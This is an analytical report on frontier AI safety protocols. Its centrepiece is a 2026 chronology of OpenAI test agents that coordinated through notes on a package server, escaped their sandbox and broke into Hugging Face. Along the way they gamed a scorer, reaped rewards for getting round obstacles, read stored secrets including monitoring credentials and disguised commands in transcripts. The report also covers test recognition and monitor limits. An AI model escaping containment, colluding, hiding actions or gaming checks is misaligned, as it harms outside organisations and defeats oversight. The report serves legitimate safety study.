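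A laboratory can test containment, monitoring and shutdown together with unannounced drills. Staff would stage a harmless imitation of an escape and measure how long the on-call team takes to stop the model's output. If the team succeeded within an hour in every one of 60 independent drills, the rule of three would support a claim that it would stop at least 95% of similar events in time. Announced drills would be less useful, because the hardest part may be deciding to stop expensive work when the evidence is unclear.

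### Tests with safeguards switched off

When every safeguard is on, a good result does not show what caused it. The model may have had no tendency to escape, or a barrier may have stopped it before the monitor had anything to detect. Testers therefore switch off some safeguards to test the remaining ones, or to see what the model does without those they disabled.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute carried out 122 runs with internet access on and classifiers (programs that detect dangerous activity) turned off. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, or about 8% of the total runs. With a sample of this size, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. The affected runs averaged almost two such actions each, so it would be a mistake to treat the 19 actions as independent events.

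These runs are evidence about how models behave when they have the opportunity to exceed their instructions. They don't show how well a sealed network would contain a model, because the network was open. To find out how many of the 19 actions the classifiers would have blocked, the Institute would have to repeat the runs with the classifiers on or put the recorded actions through them.

In September the Institute reported on tests in a fully simulated environment, again without OpenAI's cyber classifiers. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people will install, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and the targets were outside the assigned task.

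The simulation allowed the Institute to observe a complete attack without risk to outsiders. The comparison suggests that the newer model is more dangerous in this situation if nothing blocks it, but it doesn't show why. A model must both attempt an attack and have the skill to complete it. Sol may have tried less often, or tried equally often and failed more. A laboratory would need to know which, because better alignment training would address the attempts, but if Sol failed for lack of skill, the next model may succeed.

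Neither test measures the rate of such attacks in a laboratory that uses all its safeguards. That rate should be lower, but multiplying 29.2% by a barrier's failure rate from another test would not give it. The model may be most persistent in the same runs in which it is best at getting past the barrier, so the two figures can't be assumed to be independent.

### Models that recognise a test

The value of all these results depends on whether the model would behave the same way outside the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models get better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, artificial data and obstacles that seem designed to test them, so a test that appeared realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. According to Gigazine's *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説*, the post includes a chart on which newer and stronger models recognise tests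 more often in every evaluation shown.

In one OpenAI study of warnings, models that often reasoned about how a task would be monitored or rewarded obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is surprising, because one might expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being watched. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what the model believes the test is for. Perhaps a model tries to get past an obstacle when it thinks the obstacle is part of a puzzle, but respects the same obstacle when it is doing real work.

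The Institute's 29.2% could therefore be higher or lower than Astra's rate in a real network with the same safeguards off. The comparison with Sol may be more reliable, because in OpenAI's study, models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, even though the absolute rates differed. Such evidence can support a claim that one model or safeguard is safer than another, but it is less reliable for setting a numerical bound, which depends on the absolute rate.

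OpenAI has tried to make its tests harder to recognise by starting them from real conversations, with identifying details removed. Different models continue from the same point, and another language model imitates the responses of any tools they use. This allows a fair comparison between models, but mistakes in the imitated responses can still reveal to a model that it is being tested. The company's guidelines include a blocking threshold for test recognition, which prevents a laboratory from ignoring the problem. However, using the threshold requires a reliable way to tell whether a model has recognised a test, and a model may do so without mentioning it.

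OpenAI also uses auditor agents, which change a task repeatedly to find conditions under which a model misbehaves. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost data. These searches can find behaviour too rare to appear in an ordinary test. But because the auditors look for the worst conditions, their results show that a failure is possible, not how often it would happen.

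Observing AI systems during real work avoids relying on artificial tests, and OpenAI tracks how many warnings its monitors raise during training. But the company acknowledges that monitors can miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear. Its employees' work may also differ from outside users' work.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If a model's reasoning no longer shows its intention to cheat, its actions may look like honest mistakes.

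G-mean², a measure of monitoring quality, multiplies the share of bad behaviour that a monitor catches by the share of harmless behaviour it does not flag. A monitor that catches 90% of bad behaviour and wrongly flags 1% of harmless behaviour scores 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891. One that catches 99% and wrongly flags 10% gets the same score, although it misses a tenth as many real cases and raises ten times as many false alarms. A summary in OpenAI's *Research and releases* recommends adding other measures, including the risk that remains after controls have acted. That seems wise, since a laboratory worried about a catastrophe should give missed cases more weight than this score does.

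OpenAI measures monitorability during training and before deployment, and studies how training and model design affect it. It keeps the written reasoning hidden from automated graders and also relies on detectors of internal activity, which can flag a possible problem even when the written reasoning looks innocent. These detectors need separate tests, because training may also change the internal patterns they depend on.

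Staff could easily miss a loss of monitorability if they only counted warnings. If warnings fall from 100 a week to 20 during a training run, the model may be misbehaving less or hiding it better. Staff could check by regularly planting examples of misbehaviour and measuring whether the monitors still catch the same share. The examples would have to come from the latest version of the model, because a monitor could catch every example in an older model's transcripts and still miss most of the new model's misbehaviour.

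## What the 2026 incidents show about whole protocols

Staff can test a monitor by planting misbehaviour for it to catch, but a real incident tests every part of a protocol at once, including parts laboratories seldom rehearse, such as deciding to stop expensive work and telling outsiders what happened. Several AI laboratories had incidents in 2026. The best documented is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

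### Safeguards on and off in July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without direct internet access. An internal server supplied approved software packages so agents would not have to download anything from outside. A cybersecurity tool monitored the research network, and on-call staff handled its alerts.

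OpenAI had left out other safeguards because they would have hidden how capable the models were. The agents ran without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests or the standard instructions and automatic reviewer used in OpenAI's products. According to OpenAI's technical report, the product's instructions and tools can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during this test, but OpenAI measured this only after the attack.

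Monitoring of the models' written reasoning had focused on employees' coding agents, not on research work. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

So in the test most likely to produce an attack, OpenAI relied mainly on the sandbox and the network.

### Two months of warnings

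The trouble started in training on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents it could not reach. It tried to get round the network restrictions and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the package server asking for a file it was missing. Agents in other sandboxes found such notes and replied, and the server became a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. At about that time, an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access.

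| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet | A team noticed, but the work continued |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package server | Investigated an alert and let the run continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Found the break-in, rebuilt the server and closed the known flaws |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | Had just restarted its cyber evaluations |
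| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Broke into OpenAI's own research systems | Received an alert and began stopping the runs |

The most damaging decision came on 27 June, when the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run, even though responders had traced the alert to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the server as a message board. When the server failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance. They treated the problem as a flawed server and had it repaired, without asking why agents that were supposed to be isolated were working together.

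The repair also seemed to work at first, because three early attempts to get out through the rebuilt server failed. OpenAI restarted the evaluations on 7 July, and an agent was back on the internet just after midnight (UTC).

The missed warnings did further damage because they came during training. The main model in the July attack was an internal research model OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. Part of its training took place while the message board and the route to the internet existed. OpenAI later found that the model had earned rewards for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, and that its probing of infrastructure increased over part of one training run. Unlike a microbe's escape from a biology laboratory, an escape during reinforcement learning can make the model better at escaping if the escape earns a reward, so an unnoticed incident may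 make the next one more likely.

### The attack

METR, with a researcher from Redwood, investigated the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. They soon worked out the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They put much of their effort into defeating this check, which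 METR understands OpenAI had never built.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the solutions. Keeping the solutions off the internet would help if OpenAI is right, but if METR is right, it would help more to remove any impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators have said that some of its tasks may be impossible.

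The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face early on 11 July, and later that day they ran their own commands on its servers. Less than 13 hours after that, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They also copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face itself stopped the attack by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, according to the blogger Philipp Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, when Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, it had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not know either, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe.

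### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about eleven and a half days after the agents had reached the internet and more than eight days after they got into Hugging Face. Unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, which agents were breaking into, triggered the alert, rather than the attack on Hugging Face. If they had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect its agents with the attack.

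Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours since the alert, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, taken full control of a machine and created a new administrator account. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. Nothing suggests that the agents used these credentials to keep the tool from detecting their activity, but having them brought the agents close to causing a common-cause failure of containment and monitoring.

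On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and made the incident public on 21 July. By 23 July it had shut down the known work on that family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. Staff had missed another checkpoint from the same family and did not shut it down until 29 July, so stopping the models completely took ten days from the first alert.

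OpenAI also replaced much of the protocol. It removed the package server from its research systems, required virtual machines for risky code and extended monitoring of written reasoning to frontier training and evaluations. It also set out to define which behaviours staff must escalate and who may decide to stop work. Such rules might have prevented the mistake of 27 June.

### How far to trust the account

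Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI, which had reasons to make the attack look exceptional. It calls the incident "an outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. But it also published embarrassing details, including the decision to let the June run continue.

The METR investigation supports the account of the attack but not the account of the response, because OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were outside METR's scope. The training incidents and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems were also outside it. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

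OpenAI did not pay METR for the work but gave it credits to use OpenAI's models, and METR used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR stands by its findings but admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected its judgement during editing.

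One of those findings matters for every later investigation. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its actions, so that the transcript appeared to show one command when the agent had run another. All the examples were small in scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed changed the final logs available to its graders and monitors. OpenAI and METR may have examined different records. Either way, METR's finding supports OpenAI's later recommendation to keep logs that nobody can overwrite.

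### The September training run

The escape through the DNS mistake on 20 September tested some of OpenAI's changes. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours.

Detection was therefore about 1,000 times faster than in July. The comparison slightly overstates how much the monitors improved, because OpenAI had not been monitoring the agents' reasoning at all in July, but it is still strong evidence that monitoring coverage matters. Response time improved much less. In July, OpenAI took five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping the runs, and in September it took nearly half as long to stop a single run that staff already knew had reached the internet.

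The protocol itself caused the remaining delay, because the automatic stop that staff had expected did not work. An automatic safeguard that people wrongly rely on can be worse than none, since without one they would know they had to make the decision themselves.

### Other companies and a shared contractor

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that staff had misconfigured. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The earliest case was in April, according to Anadolu Agency's July report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, so at least three months passed before the public learned of it.

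Meta has also said its AI systems hacked into places they should not have, KPBS reports. In October the AI company Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). An attempted upload is much less serious than a break-in, but it would count as a warning under Mowshowitz's proposal to treat blocked attempts as incidents.

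California also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the state also refers to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, which may be the same case. If the allegation is true, agents were inside government systems at about the time OpenAI's staff decided not to stop the June run.

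Some incidents also involved outside testers. Dubach notes that OpenAI described incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a security company, as separate from the Hugging Face attack. Irregular has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a mistake in how a shared contractor sets up a test can affect every laboratory it works for. Incidents caused by the same mistake are one shared failure, not independent evidence about each laboratory's protocol. Correcting that mistake could also protect several laboratories at once.

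### The layers that failed

The table groups the failures by the part of the protocol where they occurred. It omits the Meta and Australian cases because it is unclear which safeguard failed in either.

| Layer | Where it failed | Where it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A shared server gave OpenAI's agents a way out in July, and a DNS mistake did so in September. Anthropic's staff configured tests wrongly. | On 9 July OpenAI's network controls turned one agent away, although it then found another route. |
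| Monitoring coverage | In July no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning for signs of an attack. | The September alert came within 15 minutes. |
| Review before the run | OpenAI left impossible tasks in a hacking test and ran it with guardrails off in a weak sandbox. | No clear example. |
| Response | OpenAI's staff let the June run continue, and in September they hesitated when the automatic stop failed. | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym about a day after the 19 July alert. |
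| Disclosure | Hugging Face had to announce the July attack without knowing its source. The public waited months to hear of Anthropic's earliest case. | OpenAI announced its role one day after finding the connection. |

Configuration failed in all three documented cases. This is to be expected from the seL4 assumptions, since even a sound barrier gives no protection if staff connect it wrongly. Review before the run may have been the easiest chance to prevent the July attack. Without foreseeing how the agents would escape, a reviewer would have done enough by asking whether anyone could solve the tasks and whether the sandbox was strong enough for models without their usual guardrails.

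### Pauses and restarts

OpenAI stopped work several times, but the conditions for ending a pause matter more than its length. The pause in early July lasted about two days. OpenAI restarted once it had closed the flaws it knew about, and the agents found others within about a day. Closing the known flaws was weak evidence that the rebuilt server was secure, because the same agents were still looking for a way out.

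After the attack, OpenAI set stricter conditions that required separate staff approval for each type of work, along with network limits, monitoring and review. Even lower-risk hacking tests did not restart automatically. OpenAI locked away the saved copies of the research model and stopped work on models derived from it, which went further than repairing the sandbox and trying again.

The two-week pause in RL training over the summer did not prevent the September escape. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. Cutting the training environment off from the live internet was a better reason to restart than repairing known flaws, because it reduced what a model could reach even through a flaw nobody had found.

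An 11-day halt also shows that OpenAI is willing to give up some speed, which critics had reason to doubt. But each of these stops came after models had escaped, so they don't show that the company would hold back a run that merely looked dangerous.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The state alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards and by letting agents into other people's systems, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. No court has ruled on these claims.

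California alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. KPBS notes that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found.

What counts as a loss of control is unclear. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, while his office also refers to "at least 80 cyber incidents". These descriptions differ, because an agent that leaves a note for another agent is arguably out of control but has not attacked anyone. IBTimes UK points out that the 80 are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The count also depends on how one groups events, since the July attack could be one loss of control or 700.

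California blames OpenAI for the lack of detail. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that the company answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If that is true, the protocol has a serious fault. Scott Sagan found that fear of blame had kept the American military from learning from its nuclear close calls.

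According to Smalley, OpenAI replied that California seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the major AI laboratories have found. It pointed to its technical report, the independent report, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. The cases at Anthropic and Meta show that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, but they don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled the public or withheld information from the state.

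California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, though a court could count violations differently. It matters more that the state has also asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made through misconduct. Evidence in the case might finally establish what the 80 incidents were.

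### Did the protocols fail, or did they work and improve?

The case that protocols failed is strongest for the July incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's own report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Staff could have intervened in late May, on 27 June or before the restart on 7 July. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, and OpenAI learned of its own role a week later. Bonta calls this "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

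OpenAI's defenders can reply that nobody had seen a large group of AI agents carry out such an attack, and that a protocol should also be judged by what happens after it fails. OpenAI published its mistakes, invited outside investigators, found the next escape within minutes and stopped its most important work for 11 days. Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes.

We can compare these views by looking at which failures happened again. Poor monitoring coverage did not recur in September, which is evidence of learning. Configuration mistakes did recur, despite a major effort to secure the network, and so did confusion about when to stop. OpenAI seems to have improved fastest where it could install more software, and more slowly where safety depended on constant upkeep or on someone making an unwelcome decision. Two incidents are too few to be sure of this. OpenAI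 introduced Control Room partly to deal with the problem of unwelcome decisions.

Even if OpenAI learns well, its record supports only the claim that it is reducing risk. A laboratory that improves after each escape will probably have fewer escapes, but these improvements cannot guarantee that the next one will be minor.

### What incident reports leave out

Companies choose most of what outsiders learn about these incidents. The gap between OpenAI's public disclosures and the 80 cases in California's complaint suggests that OpenAI published only a small selection. These may be the worst cases, or the ones outsiders were likely to discover anyway. Neither total includes incidents that nobody noticed.

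According to The Decoder's summary of its proposals, METR wants investigators to establish the sequence of events, which safeguards were active, whether the agent tried to deceive people and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants them to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address the cause. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In its own six days at OpenAI, METR answered many questions about what the agents did and why, but could not determine whether the fixes would work.

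Incident reports also seldom include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. If OpenAI had 80 losses of control, the rate would be 0.8% over 10,000 test runs but 0.008% over a million. OpenAI could probably publish a better figure, because it has searched millions of records of its models' work for signs of misbehaviour. But it removed some quantitative details from METR's report to protect its intellectual property.

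In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most about 3.5% of them. This percentage is not a failure rate for the protocol. The agents recruited each other through the message board, so the attack counts as one event with 700 participants.

The severity of future incidents is even harder to estimate, because none of the 2026 cases was a catastrophe. OpenAI reports that the July attack did not affect its customers' data. Yet the agents had keys to Hugging Face's production databases, private network and internal messages. They had also planted a tampered program in OpenAI's own systems, though OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it. The damage stayed limited largely because the agents were trying to pass a test. If they had tried to destroy the data instead, none of OpenAI's safeguards would have stopped them at that point.

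## Audits, embedded evaluators and legal duties

Outsiders who want more than a company's own account of its incidents need an auditor with access to the company. The auditor might check whether the written policy makes definite commitments, whether staff adhere to it, or whether a laboratory that follows it is safe.

A good result on one of these questions is weak evidence of a good result on the others, because a company can follow its procedures and still be unsafe. If, under those procedures, leaders only "may consider" a pause, for example, the company will pass an audit of adherence however dangerous its work is.

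### How much the written policies commit companies to

For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored the policies of the twelve companies that published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. They adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four dimensions that each count for a quarter of the total:

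- **Identification** covers how the company finds risks, including ones nobody has listed yet.
- **Analysis** covers how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that it has reached the limit.
- **Treatment** covers the safeguards and how the company checks that they work.
- **Governance** covers who decides, who can challenge a decision and what the public gets to see.

Within each dimension, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important. A policy scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it could hardly be better. A commitment worded as "we will" scores higher than one worded as "we may consider".

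| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
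| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The low scores partly reflect a deliberately high standard, since the older industries had decades to develop their practices. But a company that copied the best provision among the twelve companies for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could improve most in governance, where the copied policy would score 75% and the median is 20%, and these improvements need no new science.

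The most common gap was in looking for unknown risks. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of danger not already on its list. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept, and most offered research plans instead of safeguards against losing control of a model. Independent checks were also rare. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero.

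Some companies measure their risk against what competitors are doing. If each relaxes its safeguards to match the others, the industry can become less safe without anyone breaking a policy.

These scores are evidence only about documents, so a careful laboratory with a short policy could score worse than a careless one with a well-written policy. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the published evaluation results its framework had promised. The researchers also checked whether commitments were present without judging their quality, so a company could earn marks for a danger threshold that it had set far too high. Another group, AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. SaferAI also helped G42, which came third, to write its policy, as the researchers disclose. The ranking is probably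 the least useful part of their work, and the gaps that almost every company shares are harder to dismiss.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's 34% was for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it replaced in February 2026. Since 2023 the company had pledged to pause training more powerful models whenever its safeguards were not ready for them. Under an exception already in version 2, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

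In version 3.0, the exception largely became the general policy. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its safeguards, and regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. The reports are close to what Greenblatt had recommended in place of safety cases.

Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone would leave less careful companies in the lead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that this would not help anyone. The company also thought it could not build some of the safeguards for later models without help from governments. Critics replied that a pledge to pause is useful only if a company keeps it when pausing is hard, and pausing is hardest in a close race. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, worried that without fixed thresholds the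 danger could keep rising a little at a time without ever reaching a point where someone had to raise the alarm.

Anthropic may well be right about what a single pause would achieve, but every other company can use the same argument. At most one company can have a significant lead over all the rest, so if they all adopted this condition, at most one would have to pause. None would have to pause in a close race, when people are most likely to cut corners.

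A promise that a company can revise still tells outsiders what the company currently intends, and it gives employees a text to point to when a manager wants to skip a step. It also makes a retreat visible. Anthropic had to announce and defend its change, and it drew some criticism. But SaferAI's researchers found that other companies had weakened commitments without a clear explanation or a list of changes, so a reader could not easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

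But if a company revises a promise whenever keeping it becomes expensive, the promise gives no protection in the cases it was written for. NASA did this when it changed the definition of failure after cracks appeared in the Shuttle's turbine blades. Requiring notice of, say, six months before a weaker rule takes effect would prevent the rule from applying to a run already under way and give others time to object.

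### Four levels of assurance

Even a firm policy needs someone to check that staff follow it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far a reader can rely on such a check. The levels differ mainly in how long the auditors stay, what they can see and how much they have to take on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | Ready for use |
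|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, its written reasoning, the option to switch off safety filters, and some internal documents | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, records of computing use, safety cases, past incidents, and interviews across several teams | 2026 |
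| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, internal messages about safety, and authority to examine any system or decision and interview anyone relevant | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent audit teams, tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware and inspections at short notice | Perhaps late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed large investments starting soon after January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies.

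The level describes how confident the auditor is in the findings, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. At the two lower levels, auditors still depend on what the company tells them, so they can catch honest mistakes but are unlikely to catch deception. They could rule out deception serious enough to matter only at AAL-4.

Brundage and colleagues also warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor checks one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. A company might protect its public product well and leave its research systems exposed. Someone might change a filter the week after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. An AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's products in June 2026 could have been accurate in every detail without revealing the risk of the July attack, which began in an internal test with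 the products' guardrails off. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its leaders make decisions, and to withdraw a finding automatically when an assumption behind it stops being true.

Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would all get more work if companies adopted the proposal. That doesn't make the levels wrong, and the co-authors also ask for an official body to audit the auditors.

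A larger problem is that even an AAL-4 audit mostly checks adherence. Auditors who can see everything can establish that the company is telling the truth and doing what it says, but not that its safeguards will hold against the next model, because the company doesn't know that either. For that, they would need evidence from proofs, statistics and tests, all of which have limits.

### Accenture at Anthropic

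Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay of 12 September 2026 that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the laboratory with ongoing access close to an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models are aligned, according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give similar access.

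Six days later Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about those models and speak directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic admits that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and that many details are unsettled.

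Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, which also raises a question about Accenture's independence. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from a common pool or from governments, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, said in a published letter that an independent evaluator should not belong to a frontier AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings.

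Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business. In December 2025 it announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's Claude models to large companies, with plans to train about 30,000 of its staff for the work. An Accenture evaluator who reported that Claude was unsafe would damage a product that colleagues help to sell. Payment alone does not make an audit worthless, since companies also pay the accountants who audit them. But accountants work to published standards under a regulator who can punish them, and embedded evaluators have no such standards or regulator.

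Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own money. METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, though critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The field is so small that experts with no connection to any laboratory may be hard to find. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between a laboratory and an audit firm. They also want standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

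### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a laboratory that studies how to examine AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model).

- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of the monitors, still depends on an agreement about its scope.
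- **Transluce** will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. A longer assessment in early 2027 should cover how the results affect decisions to release a model.
- **Goodfire** will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- **Apollo Research** will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.

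Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role sounds a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work isn't an audit, but it may still be valuable, since debugging a training run can make the run safer.

### Apollo's agreement in detail

Apollo has published the fullest terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

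1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
2. Strong evaluations and red-team attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, monitors could detect the reasoning.

The claim about training may be the easiest to refute. OpenAI has already found that the main model in the July attack earned rewards for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. Whether that counts as subversion depends on Apollo's definition, because a model that breaks a rule to finish its task isn't necessarily working against its developers.

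The claim about internal use covers every session, so Apollo can refute it with a single example but can't confirm it by sampling. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent sessions without an attempt would show only that attempts occur in fewer than about one session in 1,000. With millions of sessions on record, that rate would allow thousands of attempts. Apollo would also have to recognise any attempt it saw, so this claim depends on the one about detectable reasoning. If the claim about detectable reasoning is false, finding no attempts in internal use is very weak evidence that there were none.

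Even if all four were true, the laboratory could still have a serious escape, because none of them covers whether the network is configured correctly or whether staff stop a run in time. Those were the failures in September. In the sketch of a safety case for a training run, Apollo's work would support the sub-claim that the model rarely tries to get out and part of the sub-claim about monitoring.

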